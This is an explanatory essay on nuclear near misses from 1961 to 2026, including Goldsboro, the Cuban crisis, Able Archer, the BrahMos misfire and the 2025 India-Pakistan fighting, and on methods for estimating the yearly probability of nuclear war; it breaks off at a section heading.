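On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia detected it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). A history by EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, reports that the rocket climbed to 1,453 kilometres through a corridor that lies between the missile silos of North Dakota and Moscow. NTI's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase* explains that Russia had received notice of the launch, but nobody passed the message up the chain of command.

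The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. According to the Nuclear Museum, he said the next day that he had used his "little black case" for the first time and had followed the missile's path from beginning to end with his commanders. One former CIA official called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". But Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) cites evidence that officials in Moscow quickly saw the mistake.

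Russian specialists are much less worried. In the BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), Podvig rates the incident three out of ten and suggests that Yeltsin's staff might have staged the briefcase scene the day after. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian nuclear expert, saw no danger, "none at all". James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that Russia had gone on some sort of alert but not a full strategic one.

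The evidence favours the calmer view. If Yeltsin did open the briefcase, he could then have given an order, but no source has shown that he or his commanders considered giving one. Russia's relations with the United States were also unusually good. But in one respect this alarm was harder to dismiss than those of 1979 and 1980, because the radar had detected a real, large rocket and the officers had to work out where it was going.

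### Two bombs in North Carolina

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) puts the power of one at 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody had armed either bomb, but engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, found within weeks that the break-up had set off steps that normally need a person. Their report is among the records in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

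As one bomb fell, the crash pulled out the safety pins that kept its generator from working. Its parachute opened, and it landed almost intact. A switch the crew had left in the "safe" position kept it from exploding. The other bomb fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its switch to "armed", but also broke the electrical contacts needed for detonation.

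Hardly anyone disputes these facts, but people disagree about how reassuring they are. The switch on the first bomb worked as designed. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, later said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted an explosion. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe (quoted in KVPR 2013). The same type of switch had failed in other incidents.

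How close the first bomb came to exploding therefore depends on how reliable its switch would be in a crash. The second bomb is a reason for concern because it shows that an impact could turn such a switch. Its arming steps had stopped, but the first bomb's had gone ahead, and only its switch stayed safe. A bomb on which both went wrong might have exploded. The first bomb was in much more danger of exploding than its designers had thought possible, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability.

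A 1959 Sandia study warned that people might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of an unannounced nuclear war. It also described nuclear safety as a matter of probability, because the Air Force wanted weapons that were ready to use. A review in the late 1960s set the maximum acceptable chance of an accidental detonation across the whole arsenal at one in a million per year. In the mid-1970s, however, Sandia's experts found they could not calculate the danger for some weapons in abnormal conditions, and listed four types that needed urgent attention.

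### India's missile in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan from an air force base near Sirsa in northern India. The missile flew for about seven minutes and struck the boundary wall of a small house, according to The Quint's *BrahMos 'Misfire'*. India took two days to acknowledge the launch, and first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. NDTV reports that the launch happened during a simulation exercise.

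In August 2022 the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedure, Janes reported. Firstpost's *IAF officer approaches Delhi High Court against defence ministry, Air Force Chief* reports that a court of inquiry blamed them for leaving the missiles' combat connectors attached on the launch vehicle before it moved. One of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, went to court and argued that he could not have prevented the launch. In his account, quoted by the Pakistani analyst Atia Ali Kazmi, two other officers ignored safety messages on the screen and a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. He also claimed that the Air Force was concealing important facts, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024). Kazmi doubts that the launch was an accident, but the missile was unarmed and hit a garden wall, which would be strange for a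 deliberate launch.

This was the only one of the six incidents in which a missile was launched by mistake. The remaining safeguards were that the missile carried no warhead and that Pakistan showed restraint. India's lawyer told the court that the incident "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. He had a reason to stress the danger, because he was arguing for Sharma's dismissal. But a mistaken launch is harder to undo than a false alarm, because Pakistan's officers had only a few minutes to judge a real missile and could not check whether it was armed.

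### Design and judgement

Independent sensors allowed officers to dismiss the alarms of 1979 and 1980. The false data had entered the system downstream of the satellites and radars, so officers could check the original signals and see no attack. In 1983 the satellites themselves were wrong, and Petrov had only the absence of radar tracks as evidence against an attack. In 1995 the sensors correctly detected a rocket, and the Russians had to judge what it was for. A false alarm is harder to dismiss, and depends more on the judgment of the people on duty, when it comes from faulty sensors or a real rocket than when false data enters the system later.

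Petrov is the clearest case in which one person's judgement mattered, but there were further checks after him. In the other alarms, several people reached the same conclusion separately, which is much safer than relying on one officer. The accidents depended less on judgement. At Goldsboro, a switch and a broken contact prevented an explosion, and nobody on the ground could have done anything. In India, if Sharma is right, the design included a warning, and people overrode it.

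Officers in 1979 and 1980 were also quick to doubt their screens, partly because a surprise attack made little sense to them at the time. Sagan thinks that in a period of serious tension, when they would already have been expecting an attack, they might have responded to the same false data by sending the bombers into the air.

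## Crises between nuclear-armed states

False alarms are most dangerous in a crisis, when both governments already expect a war. A crisis can also lead to nuclear war without a false alarm, because a government that is losing a conventional war, or thinks one is about to begin, may decide that using nuclear weapons is its least bad option.

### How a conventional clash becomes nuclear

A government may strike because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this fear in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a country would lose B people if its enemy struck first, and a smaller number, A, if it struck first itself and the enemy hit back with whatever weapons survived. If the enemy will attack with probability p, waiting costs p × B lives on average, while striking costs A lives for certain. A government that cares only about its own people would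 therefore strike first whenever

p > A/B

If striking first would cut a country's deaths only from 100 million to 90 million, its government would have to be 90% sure that an attack was coming for a first strike to lower the expected death toll. If it would cut them to 10 million, 10% would be enough. Missile submarines make crises safer because they are so hard to destroy that striking first would not reduce deaths by much. Schelling worried that suspicion reinforces itself. Each government knows that the other is making the same calculation, so when one side shows fear, the other has more reason to expect an attack.

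Conventional fighting can accidentally make a state fear that its nuclear forces are under attack. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen pointed out that an air force normally begins a war by destroying the enemy's radars and air defences, which may also protect nuclear weapons. Some missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so a pilot who bombs a conventional battery may seem to be attacking the nuclear force.

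Leaders can also lose control of their own forces. They cannot supervise every pilot and ship's captain, and an officer with nuclear weapons near the front may have to choose between firing them and letting the enemy capture them. Governments can misread each other's signals too. One may put its bombers on alert to deter an attack, and its opponent may conclude that the bombers are about to take off.

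Finally, a leader may raise the danger on purpose. Nobody would believe a threat to commit national suicide, but Schelling argued that a leader can make a believable "threat that leaves something to chance" by taking steps that might get out of hand. The threat works only if the danger is real. A losing country might go further and fire one or two nuclear weapons to shock the other side into stopping. American officials tested such limited strikes in Proud Prophet, a 1983 war game. According to Paul Bracken's *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the strikes did not make the other side back down, and the game ended with half a billion simulated deaths in the first exchanges.

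### Cuba, October 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, began secretly sending nuclear missiles to Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Both men made concessions to avoid a nuclear war, but the most dangerous moments came from events that at least one of them had not ordered or did not know about.

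Kennedy's military advisers wanted to bomb the launch sites and then invade. American intelligence thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were more than 40,000, and they had nearly a hundred nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. About 80 were for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna battlefield rockets and six for bombers. American photographs had shown a Luna launcher, but analysts had no evidence that its warheads were on the island. McNamara, the defence secretary, learned about these weapons only at a conference in Havana in 1992. He was sure that the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons if the Soviets had used them on its troops. In *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), the journalist Michael Dobbs describes how Soviet soldiers moved nuclear cruise missiles to within about 15 miles of the American base at Guantánamo on the night of 26 October.

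Historians disagree about whether the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, could have used these weapons on his own authority. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said at the Havana conference that Pliyev could fire the Luna rockets at an invasion force if he lost contact with Moscow. The Soviet defence ministry drafted such an order in September, but the minister never signed it. On 22 October Moscow told Pliyev to resist an attack without nuclear weapons, and on 27 October it repeated the ban. These documents are evidence against Gribkov's account for the most dangerous days. But the warheads had no locks that only Moscow could open, and American bombing would probably have cut communications with Moscow just as Pliyev's officers had to decide whether to obey the ban.

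On 27 October 1962 a Soviet battery in eastern Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals had given the order without asking Moscow, after failing to reach General Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba. Four days earlier Kennedy and his advisers had agreed in principle that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, American aircraft would attack the site responsible. Kennedy now decided to wait. Bombing the site would have killed Soviet soldiers in retaliation for an attack that Khrushchev had not ordered. Kennedy's advisers were trying to work out what Khrushchev meant by the attack, but he apparently blamed the Cubans, writing to Fidel Castro the next day that "you shot down one of these".

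On the same day another U-2, on a flight from Alaska to collect air samples near the North Pole, lost its way and flew over the far east of the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters went to protect it. Scott Sagan found in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that, because of the crisis alert, the American fighters were carrying air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads. The U-2 got home and neither side fired. Khrushchev later told Kennedy that his forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

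The most famous incident took place that evening in the Atlantic, where American destroyers had found a Soviet submarine, B-59, and were dropping small practice explosives to force it to the surface. Washington had told Moscow what this signal meant, but the message had not reached the crew. They had been out of contact for some time, the air was foul and the temperature was above 45°C. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried one nuclear torpedo, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

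Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. In Orlov's account, the brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, who happened to be aboard, helped to calm Savitsky, and the submarine surfaced. The claim that Arkhipov saved the world rests on this account.

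Some of the other submariners doubted that Savitsky gave such an order. They also gave conflicting accounts of whether a captain could fire the torpedo without permission from Moscow. Arkhipov described the incident at a conference in 1997, and the National Security Archive published an English translation in 2022. He said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, firing and dropping flares. The captain took this for an attack and ordered the crew to dive and ready the torpedo. Arkhipov then noticed that an American ship was signalling with a lamp, and told the captain to hold off.

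Both versions come from memories more than thirty years old, and they differ on when the danger arose. In both, the exhausted captain, Savitsky, briefly thought he was under attack and considered using a nuclear weapon, and Arkhipov was among those who stopped him. Savitsky might have changed his mind anyway. If he had fired, he would probably have sunk American warships while American bombers were on their highest alert of the Cold War, and Kennedy would have been under enormous pressure to retaliate. Savitsky could have fired without approval from anyone ashore if he was willing to act on his own, whereas several command centres would still have assessed the false alarm that Petrov dismissed.

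### Able Archer 83

Historians disagree about whether the events of November 1983, unlike those in Cuba, amounted to a crisis at all. That month NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It came at a tense time. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to place Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet territory within about ten minutes. Since 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had also been telling its officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise attack, in an operation called RYaN.

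Those who believe in a real war scare rely mainly on a 1990 review, declassified in 2015, by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that checks the work of American intelligence agencies. The review describes an unusual Soviet response, in which the air force stopped routine flights for several days, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, and units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. According to a document released in 2021, Soviet air commanders also told crews to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The board concluded that some Soviet forces were getting ready to pre-empt or answer a NATO attack launched under cover of the exercise. It thought the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

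The board also criticised an American intelligence estimate of May 1984, which had concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of war and that the alarm was largely propaganda. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, had reported that the fear was sincere.

The historian Simon Miles argues the opposite in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using archives from former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance. Their intelligence services had watched Able Archer in earlier years and knew it was an exercise. Their spy in NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. RYaN was still at an early stage, and officers who filed its reports often did not believe them. The historian Mark Kramer found no sign in the records of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that its members had discussed an imminent attack that autumn.

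Miles has the better evidence about the leaders, since men who expected a nuclear attack within days would probably have talked about it. But his archives do little to explain away the air force's alert, for which the board has better evidence. Both could be right if Soviet commanders raised their readiness as a precaution while their leaders stayed calm. Even a precaution could have been dangerous. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air force in Europe, saw reports of the alert and advised his commander not to respond in kind. He did not know how worried the Soviets might be, and the board called his decision fortunate, if ill-informed. If American aircraft had also been loading real weapons, Soviet commanders would have had much better grounds for fear than a set of coded messages.

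### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, and India fought for about two months to remove them. Around a thousand soldiers died, perhaps many more. Bruce Riedel, who attended President Bill Clinton's meeting with Pakistan's prime minister on 4 July 1999, later wrote that American intelligence had seen Pakistan preparing its nuclear arsenal for possible use. Pervez Musharraf, then head of Pakistan's army, denied it and said that the weapons were not yet ready for war. India kept its air force on its own side of the line throughout, which limited the fighting but led to more Indian deaths.

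After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India and Pakistan sent close to a million soldiers to their border and kept them there for ten months. They came closest to war in May 2002, when gunmen killed soldiers' families at an Indian army camp. American diplomacy and a promise by Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, to stop militants crossing into Kashmir helped end the standoff.

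The aftermath may have mattered more. India's army had taken about three weeks to mobilise, which gave other governments time to intervene, so its officers began planning for quick, shallow attacks. Pakistan responded by developing the Nasr, a nuclear missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, meant for use against invading tanks. Each side had a reasonable military argument, but as a result a future war might involve Pakistan's nuclear weapons within days, and those weapons would be close to the front.

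Gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan and struck targets there on 7 May. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the fighting lasted 88 hours before a ceasefire, and the two countries used drones and missiles against each other for the first time, amid disinformation and nuclear brinkmanship.

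On the last morning India hit the Nur Khan air base near Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India had not said it intended to attack the arsenal, but officers inside that headquarters could not be sure it didn't, so Posen's argument applies here. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said two months later that the military had had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. India had fired a missile of the same type into Pakistan by mistake three years earlier. Pakistan also announced a meeting of the committee that controls its nuclear weapons, probably as a signal to Washington as much as to Delhi, but its defence minister then said that no meeting had taken place.

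Sanaullah had a motive to exaggerate the danger, and neither government is known to have prepared a nuclear weapon for use. Even so, the fighting was more serious than in 1999, when India did not cross the Line of Control. Leaders in both countries may also have concluded that they can strike each other's air bases and stop before the conflict turns nuclear.

### Russia, Ukraine and Kaliningrad

In September 2022 Ukraine drove the Russian army out of most of the Kharkiv region. Ukraine's next target was the city of Kherson, where up to 30,000 Russian soldiers had a wide river behind them. President Vladimir Putin called up reservists, announced that four Ukrainian provinces were now part of Russia, and said that he would use all available means to defend Russian territory and was not bluffing.

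American officials took Putin seriously. Bob Woodward reports in *War* (2024) that intelligence agencies put the chance that he would use a short-range nuclear weapon at 50% if Ukraine surrounded his troops in Kherson. If the chance of encirclement had been one in five, for example, the chance of nuclear use by this route would have been about 10%. The United States privately warned Moscow of severe consequences, and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, spoke publicly against nuclear threats. In November the Russians withdrew across the river in good order, so it is not known what Putin would have done if they had been surrounded.

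William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of Russia using nuclear weapons. Sceptics point out that the Americans never saw Russia move warheads out of storage. Ukraine and its supporters have also repeatedly crossed supposed Russian limits, by invading the Kursk region and firing Western missiles into Russia, without any nuclear response. This is good evidence that many of Russia's nuclear threats were bluffs. It is weaker evidence about how Putin would respond to a defeat that threatened his hold on power, because he has not yet faced one.

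If Putin had fired a single short-range nuclear weapon, its importance would have depended on what happened next. Fred Kaplan's *The Bomb* (2020) describes two American war games from the Obama years in which Russia invaded a Baltic country and fired one small nuclear weapon at NATO. One group of senior officials decided to carry on with conventional weapons. The other chose to fire nuclear weapons at Belarus, a Russian ally that had taken no part in the invasion. Officials from the same government responded differently to the same situation, so it is hard to be very confident about how such a war would develop.

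The war has also shown that a country can attack part of its enemy's nuclear force without provoking a nuclear reply. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from trucks hidden deep inside Russia and destroyed or damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so the attack hardly changed its ability to retaliate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists nevertheless describes some of the war's new tactics as potentially destabilising. In November 2024 Russia had already broadened its conditions for using nuclear weapons to include a conventional attack that critically threatened its sovereignty or territory.

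NATO and Russia are more likely to face Posen's problem in Kaliningrad, a Russian province on the Baltic. Lithuania and Poland, both NATO members, separate it from the rest of Russia. Russia keeps air defences and Iskander missiles there, and the Iskanders can carry conventional or nuclear warheads. In a war over the Baltic states, NATO would want to destroy these weapons early, because they could stop reinforcements arriving by air and sea. Russia would then lose nuclear-capable missiles in the first days and could not easily replace them. In July 2025 General Christopher Donahue, the commander of the American army in Europe, said that NATO could overrun the province's defences faster than ever before. Leonid Slutsky, a senior Russian member of parliament, replied that Moscow would treat such an attack as an attack on Russia and respond as its nuclear doctrine allows. In September 2025 Russian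 drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO fighters shot some of them down.

The war in Ukraine was still going on at the end of 2026. Putin had just suffered another setback when he met Xi and President Donald Trump in November, as a key bridge between Russia and Crimea had been crippled, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Iran and the Strait of Hormuz

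Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear facilities in June 2025 could not have led to a nuclear exchange between them. Iran responded by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed within two days. The attacks may have set Iran's nuclear programme back, but the larger danger is that they may have persuaded its leaders to build a bomb in secret. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that nobody outside Iran knew what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for several weapons.

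The ceasefire did not last. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within a day. By the end of the first month they had struck 13,000 targets (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) describes a frozen war in which Iran and the United States blockade each other.

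A long blockade gives other nuclear-armed states many chances to become involved. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulating in the American armed forces claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Commanders began planning a response before they discovered that the report was false and that its writers had used AI, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. China might only have protested if the ship had been seized, but the seizure would still have been a direct clash between two nuclear-armed states, and most of the dangerous paths to nuclear war begin with such clashes.

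In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI could speed up escalation even if people make every decision. It can deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than officials can absorb them, and even accurate information can mislead. For example, AI might correctly detect that an enemy's mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official might take this for preparation to attack. Slovic and Lin also cite evidence that people judge nuclear options badly even when they have time. Researchers asked nearly 3,000 Americans about a ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner. Support for the strike was 31.6% if it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% if it would kill 2 million. When people saw both options together, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but support for either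 strike rose to 40%, because the smaller one now looked moderate. An AI system that offers a president more options could have the same effect. However, the experiment did not test AI, and its participants were members of the public rather than presidents, so the claim that AI could speed up escalation rests on reasoning rather than data. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* emphasises human choices, but Slovic and Lin are also writing about human error, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

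### Fewer limits, and a clock

Treaties between the United States and Russia used to reduce some of these dangers. The last of them, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each side inspect the other's forces and receive regular data about them. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without an agreed limit for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

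The talks seem to have made no progress. When the six months ended, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, and Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

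More warheads would make a crisis more likely only through their effect on Schelling's ratio of A to B. A country with many accurate warheads can hope to destroy more of its enemy's weapons before they are fired. Missile defence has a similar effect, since it might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. The United States plans a defence system called Golden Dome, with interceptors in space, while China is rapidly adding warheads and launchers. Neither country can yet expect to escape retaliation from submarines, but a government under pressure might still strike first if it feared that its opponent thought it could.

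In October 2025 Trump said that the United States would resume nuclear testing after 33 years because other countries were testing. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions for now (Arms Control Association, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*, 2025). By February 2026 Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) judged the risk of a return to explosive testing to be higher than it had been for decades.

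Washington then accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020 and hiding it by "decoupling", which means exploding the bomb in a way that weakens the tremors monitors detect. China called the accusation entirely unfounded and an excuse for American tests. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect such tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026). A week earlier the Russian foreign ministry had called American statements about preparing for nuclear tests especially alarming (RIA Novosti, *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026). The treaty that would ban all nuclear tests turned 30 that month with 179 ratifications, but it has never come into force. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) describes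 the voluntary pause in testing that the largest nuclear powers have kept since the 1990s as now in doubt. An underground test is unlikely to start a war, since nobody would mistake it for an attack. It would mainly affect the arms race and trust between states.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists founded in 1945, sums up its view of such trends in the Doomsday Clock, where midnight stands for global catastrophe. In January 2026 its Science and Security Board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The setting is a panel's expert judgement and cannot be converted into a probability, so estimates of the yearly risk have to come from other sources. The board also considers climate change, biological threats and AI, so the clock can move even if the nuclear danger stays the same. The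 clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis, which ended before the panel could react. The board's reasons are more useful than the clock's setting, and many of them, including the lack of talks and the three regional conflicts of 2025, are documented facts.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date for it, Reuters reports, and they announced no negotiations on limiting weapons. China has always refused to join such negotiations, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. The declaration did not mention Ukraine, Iran or Taiwan.

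## What near misses and forecasts say about the yearly chance of nuclear war

No false alarm, accident or crisis since 1945 has ended in nuclear war, so nobody can estimate the yearly risk by counting wars. Researchers have tried to estimate it by studying near misses, by using the number of decades without a nuclear war, and by asking experts. Most of their estimates are between 0.02% and 2% a year. The chance of a nuclear war within a century is 2% at the low end of that range and 87% at the high end.

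### What a near miss can prove

Even if an accident has never happened, the steps that could lead to it can be evidence of how likely it is. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the electrical engineer Martin Hellman gives the example of Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal crash until July 2000. In that crash, a tyre burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. Judged by its crashes, Concorde had until then been the safest airliner in the world. But its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than one failure in ten had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers had repeatedly seen burst tyres and pierced tanks, and could have estimated the chance of a fire and then a crash from fires on other aircraft.

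Near misses show how often the early steps towards nuclear war happen, but they are much weaker evidence about the last steps, which nobody has ever seen.

Researchers disagree about how many near misses there have been. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the British think tank Chatham House, lists 13 cases between 1962 and 2002, four of them from the autumn of 1962. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents. The counts differ mostly because the researchers used different definitions. Lewis and colleagues wanted cases in which misjudgement nearly led to nuclear use, so they left out accidents such as the one at Goldsboro. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they thought each side had raised the stakes deliberately. Baum and colleagues included wars in which nuclear weapons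 played little part, such as the Falklands War of 1982, when British ships sailed with nuclear depth charges because unloading them would have delayed the fleet. Their list also includes the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Both lists depend on what governments have released. Baum and colleagues expect that they found a larger share of American incidents than of other countries', and Lewis and colleagues warn that the lack of known cases in China and North Korea is not evidence of safety. The political scientist Andrew Bennett concludes that a fuller list could help set a lower limit on the risk, but case studies cannot produce a precise figure.

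Counting more near misses hardly changes the highest yearly risk of nuclear war that fits the record, because it also lowers the highest plausible risk for the average near miss. If each of the 13 Chatham House cases had had a 21% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance that none would do so would have been only 5%, so an average above 21% is hard to believe. The same reasoning gives an average limit of 5% for the 59 incidents that Baum and colleagues list besides the Second World War. Thirteen cases in 69 years at 21% and 59 in 73 years at 5% both come to about 4% a year.

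### Luck, or safeguards that worked

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky. They argue that individuals averted disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol, and that fear of retaliation is only one possible explanation for the absence of nuclear war.

Scott Sagan reached a similar view in *The Limits of Safety*, which compares two theories about dangerous technology. One holds that training, discipline and backup systems can make it very safe. The other holds that complicated systems with little slack will eventually fail in ways nobody planned for, and that extra safety devices can create new kinds of failure. He found that the history of American nuclear weapons fitted the second theory better than he had expected. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, an intruder triggered a safety alarm, but the wrong alarm sounded at an air base in Wisconsin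 and signalled pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear missiles.

In *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), the French analyst Bruno Tertrais examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had, with rare exceptions, been prudent. The historian Francis Gavin writes in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

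Part of this dispute is about whether good judgement counts as luck. Tertrais treats prudent people as a safeguard, while Lewis and colleagues doubt that the next person will be as prudent. One test is whether different people in the same position make the same choice. In 1979 and 1980 officers at several command posts separately concluded that the alarms were false, which supports Tertrais. In 1999, after the war in Kosovo, an American NATO general gave an order that risked combat with Russian troops at Pristina airport. His subordinate, a British general, refused, saying that he would not start World War III. Hellman suggests 50% as a first estimate of the chance that another officer would have obeyed. The outcome of that incident depended on who was there, but two generals are a tiny sample, and combat at an airport is far less serious than nuclear war.

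The peaceful end of all 13 near misses also bears on the dispute. If each had had a 30% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of escaping all of them would have been 1%. At 5% each it would have been 51%, and at 1% each, 88%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that humanity has repeatedly survived something close to a coin toss. But it is not enough to distinguish a 5% risk from a 1% risk, a fivefold difference in danger.

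The danger of a near miss also depends on how many safeguards were left. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 stopped two steps before a launch. On the submarine B-59, by some accounts, the last safeguard was persuading the captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo. If those accounts are right, Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable figure for the chance that the crew would have fired it. If there is an even chance that they are right, the figure falls to about 12%. Spread over the 71 years since 1955, that evening would add between 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points to the average yearly risk of nuclear use, about as much as all the events of some whole decades.

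### Seventy-one years without a nuclear war

The simplest method ignores near misses and uses only the fact that no nuclear war has happened. Hellman starts counting in 1955, by which time the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads and could retaliate. The formula for yearly risk gives the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 71 years without nuclear war |
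|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 3% | 12% |
| 4% | 6% |
| 10% | 0.06% |

A constant risk of 10% a year is almost impossible to reconcile with the record of 71 years without nuclear war. Risks of 0.1% and 1% both fit that record well, so a single estimate also requires an assumption about which risks were plausible beforehand. A rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treats every risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely at the start, which gives a yearly risk of 1/(71 + 2), or about 1.4%. Assuming instead that the risk is equally likely to lie in each tenfold band from 0.001% to 10% gives about 0.2% from the same 71 years.

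Baum and colleagues note that counting the Second World War as one nuclear war in 72 years also gives a probability of about 1.4% a year. They reject this figure because only one country had nuclear weapons in 1945, so no other country could retaliate with them.

The economist Carl Lundgren (2013) used more of the historical record in *What Are the Odds?*. He considered nuclear wars that start directly from a crisis, from an accident or misperception, or from a large conventional war. He updated his estimates in light of history using Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. He concluded that the expected chance of a nuclear war during the first 66 years of the nuclear age had been more than 50%, or at least 1% a year. If he is right, avoiding nuclear war until then was about as lucky as winning one coin toss.

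### Evidence that only survivors can see

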